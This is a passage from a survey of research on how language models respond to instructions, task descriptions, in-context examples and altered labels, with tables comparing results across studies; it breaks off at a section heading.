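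Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, studied simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. They averaged each attention head's output over prompts that the model answered correctly. Then they gave the model an uninformative prompt, inserted one head's average output, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. They added together the average outputs of the 20 most effective heads to get what is called a function vector. In the best models, adding a function vector derived from prompts with instructions while the model answered a bare question raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%.

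The uninformative prompts closely resemble the random-noun prompt. The researchers replaced instructions with strings of tokens about as probable as the originals, passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for a different task. They point out that an instruction for the wrong task still conveys that there is a task. Likewise, the random-noun prompt keeps the informative words "Examples with similar".

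The models mostly used different attention heads for instructions and examples. The two top-20 sets shared 7 heads in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. This is still well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from the 3B model's 672 heads would share 0.6 on average. Adding both the instruction and example vectors usually worked better than adding one, which suggests that they contain different information, but in some cases adding the same vector twice did just as well. Davidson and colleagues rightly say that they cannot rule out a common representation that their method missed.

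A year later, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found attention heads whose output described the task instead of the answer. They translated each head's output into the closest vocabulary words. For "The capital city of Japan is", some heads produced "cities", and for a question about antonyms, some produced "opposite". On average, 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and examples.

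The two results are compatible, because Davidson's group selected heads by their effect on the answer and Yang's group selected them by whether their output named the task. The second criterion is fairly loose, since a head qualified if its top ten words included one match in at least 10% of prompts. But Yang's group also tested the heads by copying their average outputs into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". This recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect.

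These heads' outputs were weaker in prompts that the model got wrong, and strengthening them corrected some of the errors. An ambiguous example could also weaken them. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea", the model completed "Bluesmobile" with "America" instead of the manufacturer, "Dodge", because North Korea can be either the missile's maker or its country. A true description of the examples might help in such a case by favouring one reading. The translation prompt had no comparable ambiguity for the description to resolve, since the instruction already named both languages.

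Alpaca was instruction-tuned and XGLM was not, which may matter here as well. Bigoulaeva and colleagues compared OLMo 2 before and after instruction tuning. The untuned version also condensed instructions into hidden states, but those states directed the later layers towards the right way of processing the question only after tuning. Davidson and colleagues found that function vectors from tuned models could raise the accuracy of some untuned ones almost to the tuned level, so an untuned model may be able to act on such a state without being able to produce it. A probe might therefore find "similar words" clearly represented in XGLM even if the description had no influence on its translations, and researchers would need patching to tell whether the same was true of Alpaca.

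## What happens when instructions or labels lose their meaning?

Researchers have altered instructions and labels much more often than descriptions. An irrelevant instruction usually does little harm if examples or training already make the task clear. An instruction to give a different answer, or examples with flipped labels, can change most of a model's answers, but some models, especially small ones, keep giving the usual answer.

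### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, by Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick, is an influential early test of instructions. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another and answer "yes" or "no". Webson and Pavlick wrote over 30 templates to go with the sentence pairs, in five categories:

| Category | Example of the added text |
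|---|---|
| Instructive | Are we justified in saying that …? |
| Moderately misleading | Can that be paraphrased as …? |
| Extremely misleading | Is this a sports news? |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long |
| Empty | (none) |

Models did as well with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones, regardless of how many examples they had. They did far worse with empty templates. So the presence effect was large and the content effect was close to zero, much as with the random nouns. Results for misleading templates were less consistent. One version of T0, an instruction-tuned model, did worse with extremely misleading templates than with moderately misleading ones, while the older model ALBERT did better with the extreme ones.

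These results are less relevant to in-context learning than they seem, because Webson and Pavlick fine-tuned most of their models on the examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model that a remark about bonito flakes comes before a yes-or-no judgment. The exception was GPT-3, which was given 16 examples in its prompt without fine-tuning. It performed about equally well with all the templates except the empty ones, where it scored below 50%.

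T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets, was also tested with no examples and no fine-tuning. It was the only model whose scores differed significantly between instructive templates and every other category, so it did use some of their meaning. But it scored 78% with the template "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a proper instruction. Experts wrote the sentences, and all of them were grammatical, so a model that answered this question correctly would have said "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ was evidently still predicting whether the second sentence followed from the first, although the question was only about grammar.

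The models depended heavily on the meaning of the answer words, and much less on the templates that explained the task. After fine-tuning on 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant that the second sentence followed from the first than when "no" did. T0 often learned faster from a misleading question with the answers "yes" and "no" than from a proper instruction with the answers "cat" and "dog".

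### Unrelated instructions in translation

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, tested instructions on XGLM, with test sentences from FLORES-101. This is the same model and collection that Tang and colleagues later used for descriptions. Each prompt had eight examples, and a fixed phrase joined every source sentence S to its translation T. Seven of the phrases were sensible and seven were not, and they form natural pairs. These are the average BLEU scores over six directions between English, German and Russian, with German to English as the illustration:

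| Sensible phrase | BLEU | Altered phrase | BLEU | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = T | 25.12 | S $ T | 24.95 | +0.17 |
| S can be translated to T | 24.98 | S can be summarized as T | 25.10 | −0.12 |
| S Translate from German to English: T | 24.70 | S Translate from English to German: T | 24.83 | −0.13 |
| S Translate to English: T | 24.50 | S Compile to English: T | 24.50 | 0.00 |
| S English: T | 18.91 | S German: T | 18.62 | +0.29 |
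| S is equivalent to T | 12.07 | S is not equivalent to T | 11.57 | +0.50 |
| German: S English: T | 9.85 | German: S German: T | 10.26 | −0.41 |

The content of the phrase had an average effect of 0.04 BLEU and never more than 0.50, while its form made a difference of up to 15 points. Even the word "not" had little effect, but an equals sign did more than twice as well as "is equivalent to".

However, the phrase appears in every example. After seeing eight German sentences that "can be summarized as" their English translations, a careful human reader would also translate the ninth. XGLM may have used the meaning of "summarized" at first and then followed the examples, so the result mainly shows that examples outweigh a phrase that contradicts them.

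Translation scores depended heavily on the content of the examples. When Zhu and colleagues paired each source sentence with the translation of a different sentence, the score for German to English fell from 37.37 to 0.00. Reversing the direction of all eight examples reduced it to 3.42. Position also had an effect, since with six of the eight examples reversed, XGLM scored 30.49 when the reversed examples came first and 20.71 when they came last.

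Chitale, Gala and Dabre (2024), in *An Empirical Study of In-context Learning in LLMs for Machine Translation*, varied an instruction at the top of the prompt instead. This instruction is more like a description because the examples didn't repeat it. They tested models with 7 billion weights from the Llama 2 and BLOOM families on European and Indian languages, with one, four or eight examples. Some prompts had no instruction, or only an instruction to infer the task from the examples. Others had an instruction that gave the opposite translation direction or described a task unrelated to translation.

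All the models still translated into the right language, at slightly lower quality. The chat models were somewhat sensitive to the instruction with only one example, and less so with more. Two models with further training in translation were hardly affected even with one example. But damaged examples lowered the scores even when the instruction was clear.

The small loss in quality is consistent with some use of the instruction's meaning. We would also expect a small loss if the instruction mostly repeats what the examples already show, because removing one of two sources of the same information may not reduce quality much, even for a model that uses both.

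### Instructions that ask for a different answer

An instruction matters more when following it changes which answer is right. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave models familiar tasks but told them to choose an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. The prompts contained no solved examples, so nothing in them contradicted the instruction.

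Farajidizaji and Raina counted how often a model gave the usual answer anyway. They included only questions that it had answered correctly under a normal instruction, since a model that can't solve a problem may comply by accident. If y is the usual correct answer, the failure rate is

F = P(ŷ(contrary) = y | ŷ(normal) = y),

where ŷ is the model's answer under each instruction. They tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, an instruction-tuned model family, with three wordings of each instruction. The average failure rates, in percent, include these:

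| Weights | Reading test (RACE-M) | Science questions (ARC-C) | Film reviews | Financial news | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7 | 79.8 | 93.6 | 97.7 | 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 98.0 | 92.1 | 84.1 | 94.1 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 80.7 | 36.1 | 36.8 | 32.5 | 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 25.1 | 20.1 | 49.9 | 57.3 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 4.2 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 2.4 | 17.7 |

On the reading test, the largest model chose the correct option 95% of the time under the normal instruction and 4% of the time under the contrary one, though only one line of the prompt changed. Irrelevant instructions could not have revealed an effect this large, because they give the model nothing else to do.

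The trend with size has exceptions. The 9-billion-parameter model complied less often than the 4-billion model on film reviews and financial news, and the 27-billion model did worse than the 9-billion model on MultiArith. The arithmetic figures for the smallest models are also based on few problems. The smallest model solved only about 9% of the 180 MultiArith problems under the normal instruction, so its failure rate is calculated from roughly 16 problems.

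Averages over three wordings can be misleading in the middle of the range. On financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model's average failure rate was 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points, so it must have followed one wording nearly always and another hardly ever. XGLM and Alpaca are close to this size, though much older, so the single true wording in the translation study could easily have been unrepresentative.

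A high failure rate doesn't mean that a small model failed to understand the instruction either. For multiple choice and sentiment, Farajidizaji and Raina switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and compared the probabilities of the permitted answers at the first token of the reply. The model had to identify the right answer and then avoid it in a single pass through its layers. A small model may understand "incorrectly" but be unable to do both steps without writing out its reasoning. Farajidizaji and Raina acknowledge that their measures show when models fail but not why.

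*Inverse IFEval* (2025) is a benchmark that covers a wider range of instructions that go against a model's training. Its eight categories include deliberately wrong answers, code without comments and unconventional formatting.

### Random labels

Labels are a different case because they are part of the examples and also the words the model must choose its answer from. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct label of every example with a random one from the permitted set. They tested six models, from 774 million to 175 billion weights, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt.

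Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The examples still helped, so a good part of their benefit must have come from something other than correct labels. Min and colleagues attribute it to what the examples show about the permitted labels, the kind of text in the inputs and the layout of the input-label pairs.

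Random labels remove information without consistently misleading the model. With two possible labels, about half of the random ones will be correct. A model that already associates "great film" with "positive" can ignore the noise and rely on that association. Random labels are similar in this respect to the random nouns in the translation study.

Min and colleagues also used random English words as labels, an even closer match for "similar opportunist". The effect depended on how they obtained the model's answer. In the usual "direct" method, the model estimates the probability of each label given the text, P(label | text). In the "channel" method, it estimates the probability of the text given each label, P(text | label). Compared with random labels from the permitted set, random words lowered the direct models' scores by 5 to 16 points and the channel models' scores by at most 2. A direct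 model has to produce the right label, which is harder when the examples don't show which words are permitted, while a channel model is given the label as input.

A translation model likewise reads a description's noun but never has to produce it, so the channel result makes the small effect of random nouns less surprising.

Models with the labels removed performed about as badly as models given no examples, or worse. Putting meaningless words where the labels belonged worked better than leaving them out, which is another sizeable presence effect.

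The finding that random labels barely matter does not hold in every case. In the most extreme case, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 14 points on a financial news dataset. Min and colleagues suggested that correct outputs might also be unnecessary in tasks such as free text generation. For translation, there is strong evidence against this. Mismatched example pairs reduced XGLM's BLEU score to zero, even though every output in those examples was a real sentence in the right language.

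### Flipped and unrelated labels

When labels are flipped, every positive review in the prompt is labeled "negative" and every negative review "positive". If the model follows the examples, it will flip the labels of new reviews too, and its accuracy against the true labels will fall below 50%. Its accuracy will hardly change if it relies on the usual meaning of the words instead.

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues ran this test on five model families, with 16 examples of each class in the prompt. Small models changed few of their answers, and their accuracy often stayed above 50% even when every label was wrong. The average for text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%.

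Even a model that reversed all its answers would not reach 0%, because reversal turns its old mistakes into correct answers. Suppose that its accuracy is a with correct labels and that the flipped labels reverse a share f of its answers, equally often for right and wrong ones. Its new accuracy is then

A = a · (1 − f) + (1 − a) · f,

which gives

f = (a − A) / (2a − 1).

For text-davinci-002, f = (0.903 − 0.225) / 0.806 ≈ 0.84, so the examples reversed about five answers in six.

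Jerry Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with unrelated words, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive. The model can learn what these words stand for only from the examples. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On two of the harder tasks, two smaller versions of Codex, OpenAI's programming model, stayed near chance, while the largest scored over 80%.

Instruction tuning had opposite effects in the two tests. With unrelated labels, the instruction-tuned version of Google's smallest PaLM model, which has 8 billion weights, scored 9.6 points higher than the original. With flipped labels, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, but no instruction-tuned version fell below chance. Instruction tuning seems to have improved learning from examples, but to have increased reliance on the usual meaning of the label words even more. This does not hold for every kind of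 tuning, since text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, reversed most of its answers when the labels were flipped.

Even large models don't always give priority to the labels when they already have firm expectations about a subject. Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, asked models including GPT-4o to write rules for distinguishing two groups, such as truthful and deceptive hotel reviews. With single prompts, GPT-4o's best rules were on average 68.56% accurate when it had seen 30 labelled examples and 68.62% when it had seen none. Flipping the labels also made little difference.

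### Can small models learn inverted labels?

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, concluded that models with 1 to 12 billion weights cannot learn inverted labels from a few examples. The study covers eight models and eight classification tasks, with one to eight examples in each prompt. It swapped the labels in two-label tasks and rotated them in tasks with more labels. For example, "world" became "sports" and "sports" became "business".

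Krishna Kumar measured how often the answer matched each of three labels:

- **Accuracy:** the true label, y.
- **Prior alignment:** the model's own answer without any examples.
- **Prompt alignment:** the label that the examples imply, which is φ(y) if φ is the inversion.

The main evidence for the conclusion is a fourth measure, the "semantic override rate", which was exactly zero in every condition. It is the probability that an answer matches the true label and the inverted one at the same time:

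P(ŷ = y and ŷ = φ(y)).

But the inversion always changes the label, so φ(y) never equals y, and no answer can match both. The rate would be zero even for a model that followed the inverted examples perfectly. Prompt alignment, the measure that would detect success, was 52.6% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the film reviews in SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset.

The accuracy figures are more informative. These are the results for all eight models on SST-2, with the share of reversed answers from the formula above:

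| Model | Correct labels, 8 examples | Inverted labels, 4 examples | Inverted labels, 8 examples | Answers reversed with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9% | 66.4% | 37.4% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 92.5% | 68.6% | 47.4% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 90.7% | 68.0% | 55.8% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 91.8% | 80.7% | 60.9% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 64.7% | 52.1% | 48% |
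| Gemma 3 1B | 84.2% | 73.5% | 66.9% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.7% | 84.8% | 81.6% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93.1% | 73.0% | 63.0% | 35% |

No model fully adopted the inverted labels, but only Gemma 3 4B came close to ignoring them. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B reversed about two thirds of its answers. Mistral fell to 37.0% on another set of film reviews, though it also did unusually badly on that set with correct labels.

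The experiment stopped at eight examples, while accuracy was still falling steeply. The base Llama model lost 29 points between four and eight examples. Jerry Wei's group used 32 examples for a two-label task. With that many, some of these small models might have reversed nearly all of their answers, so it is too strong to conclude that they cannot.

The prompts also gave the models a reason not to follow the examples. Each prompt began with an ordinary instruction to classify the review as positive or negative, which inverted labels contradict. A model that kept to the true labels may have been following that instruction. This could explain why the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B reversed fewer answers than the base version, but so could the finding that instruction tuning makes models rely more on the usual meaning of labels.

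Accuracy below 50% isn't always a sign of reversal. With inverted labels, three models scored between 34.6% and 36.4% on ETHOS, a hate-speech dataset, but they had scored between 30.2% and 41.3% with no examples, probably because they favoured one answer. The film reviews are better evidence of reversal, because the models that fell below 50% on them had scored well above 50% without examples.

On tasks with more labels, some models gave inconsistent answers instead of following the new rule. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sorted news articles into four topics, 43.9% of its answers were correct, 20.8% matched the rotated labels, and 35.3% matched neither.

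*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports more favourable results for small models. It scores answers against the flipped labels, so a model scores higher if it learns the new rule. Every model did better on these tasks with examples than without, including two with about 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights. Improvement is a lower standard than complete reversal, but it shows that small models can learn something from flipped labels.

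### Where false labels take hold

False labels clearly affect a model's internal processing. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) compared correct labels with consistently wrong ones in 11 models on 14 classification datasets. In prompts with up to 40 examples, GPT-J's average accuracy was 65.5% with correct labels and 37.4% with wrong ones.

To see where the gap arose, they used a method called the logit lens. A model normally turns the hidden state from its last layer into scores for each possible next token. The logit lens applies the same final step to the hidden state h from an earlier layer ℓ:

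scores(ℓ) = W · LayerNorm(h(ℓ)),

where LayerNorm rescales the hidden state and W is the matrix that converts it into scores. The result is the answer that the model would give if it skipped its remaining layers.

In GPT-J's early layers, prompts with correct and false labels gave about the same accuracy. On nearly all the datasets, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14, about halfway through the model. After that, accuracy continued to rise with correct labels but fell with false ones. On all but one dataset, the answer from the first 16 layers was more accurate than the final one. The usual meaning of the labels seems to have shaped the answer first, and the false examples then changed it.

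Attention heads caused most of this change. When the labels were wrong, switching off the heads in GPT-J's later layers raised its accuracy from 37.4% to 47.6%. Switching off the other main component of those layers raised it only to 38.0%.

Halawi and colleagues then used a small artificial dataset to look for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples in the same class as the test input. In one prompt, several vegetables were labeled "sport", and when the model reached "beet", one such head attended to "sport" in the earlier examples. Removing the five strongest heads, about 1% of GPT-J's total, narrowed the gap between correct and false labels by an average of 38.9% on the 14 real datasets. Removing five random heads had little effect. The five strongest heads also raised the false label's score much more than the true label's, so they were copying the false label into the answer.

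Random labels lowered accuracy more here than in the earlier study. With 40 examples, they reduced GPT-J's accuracy by 15 points, while consistently wrong labels reduced it by 28. The claim that correct labels hardly matter therefore holds only for some models and numbers of examples.

### How the parts of a prompt compare

These experiments differ in their models and scores, so the sizes of the effects are only roughly comparable. What separates the large effects from the small ones is mostly whether the altered text changes the answer that the prompt calls for:

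| Part and alteration | Models | How much the meaning matters | Does the answer depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description: swapped or random nouns | XGLM, Alpaca | Too little to detect; probably less than one COMET point | No. The correct translation stays the same. |
| Instruction: unrelated, with examples | XGLM; Llama 2 and BLOOM families | At most 0.5 BLEU in XGLM; a slight loss in the others | Hardly. The examples show the task. |
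| Instruction: contrary, no examples | Qwen3.5 | Little in the smallest models; up to 91 points in the largest | Yes. A different answer becomes right. |
| Labels: random | Models from 774 million to 175 billion weights | Usually 0 to 5 points; 15 for GPT-J with 40 examples | Only partly. The model may already know the task. |
| Labels: unrelated words | GPT-3, Codex and PaLM families | A large loss in small models, a small one in large models | Yes. Only the examples show what each word stands for. |
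| Labels: flipped | Models from 1 billion weights upwards | From about 10 points to nearly 70 | Yes, if the model follows the examples. |

Results on labels do not carry over to descriptions, partly because a label is a possible answer. A model can follow flipped labels by copying the label from a similar example, and GPT-J has attention heads that do this. Copying from a description doesn't help, since the word "syntax" doesn't belong in a translation of a sentence about trade. The description would instead have to change how the model uses the examples. This process is less direct, and the experiments on labels don't test it.

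False labels also imply a specific wrong answer. If every positive review in the prompt is labeled "negative", then to follow the pattern, a model would have to label the next positive review "negative" too. But swapping the two descriptions doesn't change the correct translation of the test sentence, so a model that relied on them might use the wrong pair and still translate the sentence correctly.

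Repetition widens the difference between the flipped-label and translation results. A prompt with flipped labels repeats its false rule in every example, while each description in the translation study appeared once. On SST-2, one example with a flipped label lowered the accuracy of the base Llama 3.1 8B by 4.2 points compared with one correct example, while eight lowered it by 54.5.

The weak effect of random labels doesn't show that descriptions are unimportant. A model can do without correct labels because it learned in training how "positive" and "negative" relate to film reviews, but training can't have taught it why someone chose these four sentences for this prompt. It could infer the reason by comparing the sentences with the test input, or it could use the description. To find out which it does, researchers need a task whose answer can't be determined from the examples alone but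 can be once the description is added.

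## When does the meaning of a description change the answer?

The descriptions in the translation study contained hardly any information that could change the translation. Other experiments put information the model needs into a short statement, and in several of them the statement's meaning changed most of the answers.

Let E be the examples in a prompt, x the test input, D a true description and y a possible answer. The description is redundant if

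P(y | x, E, D) = P(y | x, E)

for every y. An ideal reader would then answer the same way with or without it.

Real models can respond even to redundant wording. Kim and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The two sentences alone determined the right answer, but a prompt that emphasised contradiction still raised the share of contradictions the model recognised from 80.7% to 97.0%. Overall accuracy rose only from 85.8% to 86.4%. If a redundant description has no effect, the model might still use a description it needed.

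### What models infer from the examples alone

Examples do more than show a model which task to do. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced correct examples with other correct examples, and some models did far worse. Their prompts for the film reviews in SST-2 contained 32 examples, each repeating an instruction to do sentiment analysis and answer only "positive" or "negative". The researchers edited the example sentences to reverse their sentiment and updated the labels to match. For instance, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say …", with the label "negative".

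No label was false, but accuracy on ordinary reviews fell as the share of edited examples rose. The last column is a control in which neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", replaced all the example sentences:

| Model | None edited | 50% edited | 75% edited | All edited | All neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 100.0% | 95.0% | 80.3% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 98.9% | 96.6% | 90.9% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
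| Gemma 4 2B (2026) | 99.8% | 99.1% | 95.9% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B (2026) | 100.0% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B (2026) | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

Llama 2 7B scored 96.4% with no examples, so adding 32 correct examples made it much worse. The scores of the largest new models barely changed, but the test set seems to have had only about 110 sentences, and with scores this close to 100%, a small loss would have been hard to detect.

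Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that a model uses the examples to infer what kind of input to expect and which of its features matter. If every example reverses the sentiment of its key word, the model may apply the same reversal to an ordinary review. That is plausible, but a simpler process could produce the same scores. The model may overlook "can't" in the edited examples, which would then look like flipped labels because they pair words like "wonderful" with the label "negative". Llama 2 7B reversed about 43% of its answers, according to the formula for flipped labels.

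The same study's logic puzzles avoid this problem. The researchers added distracting facts to eight examples and shuffled the premises, but didn't change the reasoning or the answers. On the hard puzzles, accuracy fell from 57.8% to 51.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 85.9% to 84.6% for Gemma 4 31B. The smaller model still lost accuracy, but much less than on the film reviews.

A description could correct this kind of wrong inference. The instruction in the SST-2 prompts named the task but did not describe the kind of sentence to expect. A line such as "These examples contain negations, but the review below may not" would do so, and might recover some of the 43 points that Llama 2 7B lost. The study did not test such a line.

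### Rules beside ambiguous examples

A description can help most when the examples fit two rules equally well. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) built the AmbiBench benchmark on this idea in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*. For example, the sentence "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. The prompt gave two sentences, one labelled X and the other Y, and the labels could have depended on either the animal or the location.

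An instruction above the examples told the model to output X if the sentence contained an animal and Y otherwise. The control prompt replaced the category with "[category withheld]", which removed only the information that the examples lacked and kept the form of the instruction and the permitted answers. Each model answered 720 prompts of each kind, with the order of the examples, their layout and the assignment of letters chosen at random.

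Without the category, people and many of the models scored about 50%, so the content effect could be as large as 50 points. People reached 100% on all but one of the six tasks when they saw the category. Two OpenAI models trained on human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, scored nearly as well. The other models did poorly, including the original GPT-3 with 175 billion weights.

These failures are informative because the models needed the category to do better than chance. A redundant instruction can't explain them, as it can for the translation prompts. The models all date from 2022 or earlier, but the design would work just as well on a current one.

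Logically ambiguous examples may not seem ambiguous to a reader with strong expectations. People scored 100% on the AmbiBench task about negation even when the category was missing, presumably because "may not" stood out. Models also favour some features over others. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), the sentiment and topic of the example texts predicted their labels equally well, and GPT-3 strongly favoured sentiment. An instruction could shift it towards topic, but such interventions worked less well when the model strongly preferred the other feature.

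If a model weighed the evidence for two rules, A and B, by the laws of probability, these influences would add up:

log [P(A | E, D) / P(B | E, D)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + log [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] + Σ log [P(eᵢ | A) / P(eᵢ | B)].

The terms on the right are the model's initial preference, the evidence from the description and the evidence from each example eᵢ. The equation assumes that the description and the examples are independent given the rule. Ambiguous examples contribute zero, so the description determines which rule is favored unless the initial preference outweighs it.

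*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris", which fit both "capital" and "largest city", although the two rules give different answers for the United States. The pairs "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" rule out "capital". In a related experiment, models had to name the sport associated with a country. Qwen3-235B, a large model from 2025, was right 20.2% of the time with eight ambiguous examples and 60.2% of the time with eight that pointed clearly to one rule. The prompts had no descriptions, but the 40-point gap is a rough guide to how much a good description might add.

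### How examples outweigh a false marker

The evidence from the examples grows with their number, while a description usually appears only once. Suppose that each example adds α to the log-odds of the right rule and that a single false description subtracts c. If the model has no initial preference, N examples outweigh the description once

N > c / α.

If every example has a different false marker that subtracts d, the total is N · (α − d), so more examples help only if α is larger than d. Tong and colleagues derive a more general version.

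They then tried it on Qwen3-235B with between 1 and 50 solved additions in the prompt. In one version, × replaced the plus sign throughout, though every answer was still a sum. The probability of the correct answer changed sharply at first as examples were added, then settled. In another version, each example used ×, / or − at random, and the probability still made large jumps after dozens of examples. This fits the derivation, but the experiment used the same test question throughout, so other sums might behave differently.

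A test of whether a model uses descriptions should therefore include few examples. With many, the model could find the rule from the examples alone, and the test would not show that it uses the description when it has fewer examples.

### Notices that words have changed their meaning

A prompt with flipped labels can also state information the model needs. Krishna Kumar inverted the labels under an ordinary instruction that didn't mention the change. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) disclosed the inversion in the prompt, before the examples. One notice stated that negative meant positive and positive meant negative. Another told the model to flip the meaning of all answers, and a third told it to ignore all prior knowledge.

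On film reviews with flipped labels, the notices helped LLaMA 65B and Falcon 40B when there were few examples, but not when there were many. They had surprisingly little effect on Llama 2 70B. The benefit may have faded partly because the examples came to provide the same information. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy levelled off lower than with ordinary labels, which left room for the notices to help.

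In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B, a 2024 model, to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", and then had it complete a sentence like "The cat chased the tiny gray …". Across 870 ordered word pairs, the average probability of the redefined word ("letter") rose from 0% to 59%, and that of the ordinary word ("mouse") fell from 18% to 2%.

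The reverse redefinition, "mouse" as "letter", was a good control because it contains the same two words. It didn't produce this reversal for the sentence about the cat, although mentioning a word seems to have made that word slightly more likely. Unlike the swapped descriptions in the translation study, this swap changed which word was right, and the model's answers changed accordingly.

A single ordinary sentence could undo the redefinition. After the model had learned that "letter" meant "mouse", adding a sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" made it prefer "mouse" again. Adding "The letter eats crumbs", which follows the new rule, left the effect of the redefinition almost unchanged. Without a redefinition, the added sentences had little effect. The model therefore seems to have compared the stated rule with how the next sentence used the words, and given more weight to usage when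 the two disagreed.

Larger models also sometimes fail to follow redefinitions. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) tested three frontier models on 30 logic and circuit problems that gave familiar operators or components a new meaning. The models persistently used the usual meaning instead. The problems were designed to trap the models, so the results don't show how common this failure is in ordinary use.

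### Statements about which text to trust

A heading can also help a model choose between two conflicting texts. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models on 59 official corrections to EU law. The models saw each original passage with its corrected version, in both orders, and had to choose which was correct and applicable.

Without labels, the four larger models mostly chose by position. They chose the second passage in 82% to 95% of cases and picked the same version in both orders for only 44 of 236 pairs. When the passages were labeled "original text" and "corrigendum", each with its date, these models chose the correction 99% to 100% of the time and were consistent for 235 of the 236 pairs. The fifth model, Mistral 7B, chose the correction in 65% of cases.

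The passages evidently gave the models little basis for choosing an answer, so the choice must have depended on the labels. The models may have used the word "corrigendum", the later date or both. Removing the dates would separate the two cues, and testing nonsense labels would show how much of the gain came from having labels at all.

Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, included a nonsense label in a similar experiment. They took 500 multiple-choice questions and put a false statement before each, such as "The answer is (B)". The statement stayed the same while the word in front of it changed. These are the shares of questions on which each model gave the false answer, next to its accuracy when the statement was absent:

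| Model | Accuracy without the statement | No label | "Instruction:" | "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 85.4% | 72.4% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | 77.4% | 44.6% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | 42.0% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 29.4% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 32.0% |

The one word in front of a sentence can change a recent model's answers. GPT-5.5 gave the false answer to 421 questions under "Instruction:" but not under "Example:", and no question showed the reverse.

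For Llama 3 8B, the invented label "Zorple:" serves as the control. The model gave the false answer 88.4% of the time with it, 15.0 points more often than with no label, so the effects divide as follows, in percentage points:

| Label | Total effect | Presence effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Instruction:" | +12.0 | +15.0 | −3.0 |
| "Example:" | −41.4 | +15.0 | −56.4 |

The result for "Example:" shows that Llama 3 8B did not ignore the meaning of labels, but an experimenter who had tried only "Instruction:" and "Zorple:" might have concluded that it did. Similarly, the finding that random nouns do as well as "words" and "syntax" applies only to those two nouns. The meaning of other descriptions could still have a large effect.

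It is less clear how the word "Example" works. The researchers also nested one label inside another and concluded that the outer label limits the inner one's effect. GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 82.6% of the time with "Reference:" alone, 28.2% with "Example:" around "Reference:", and 26.2% with "Reference:" around "Example:". Since the order made almost no difference, a model that became more cautious whenever it saw "Example" would have produced similar figures.

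On school arithmetic problems, GPT-5.5 never adopted the answer from a misleading earlier solution. It could solve these problems without relying on that solution.

### Examples marked right or wrong

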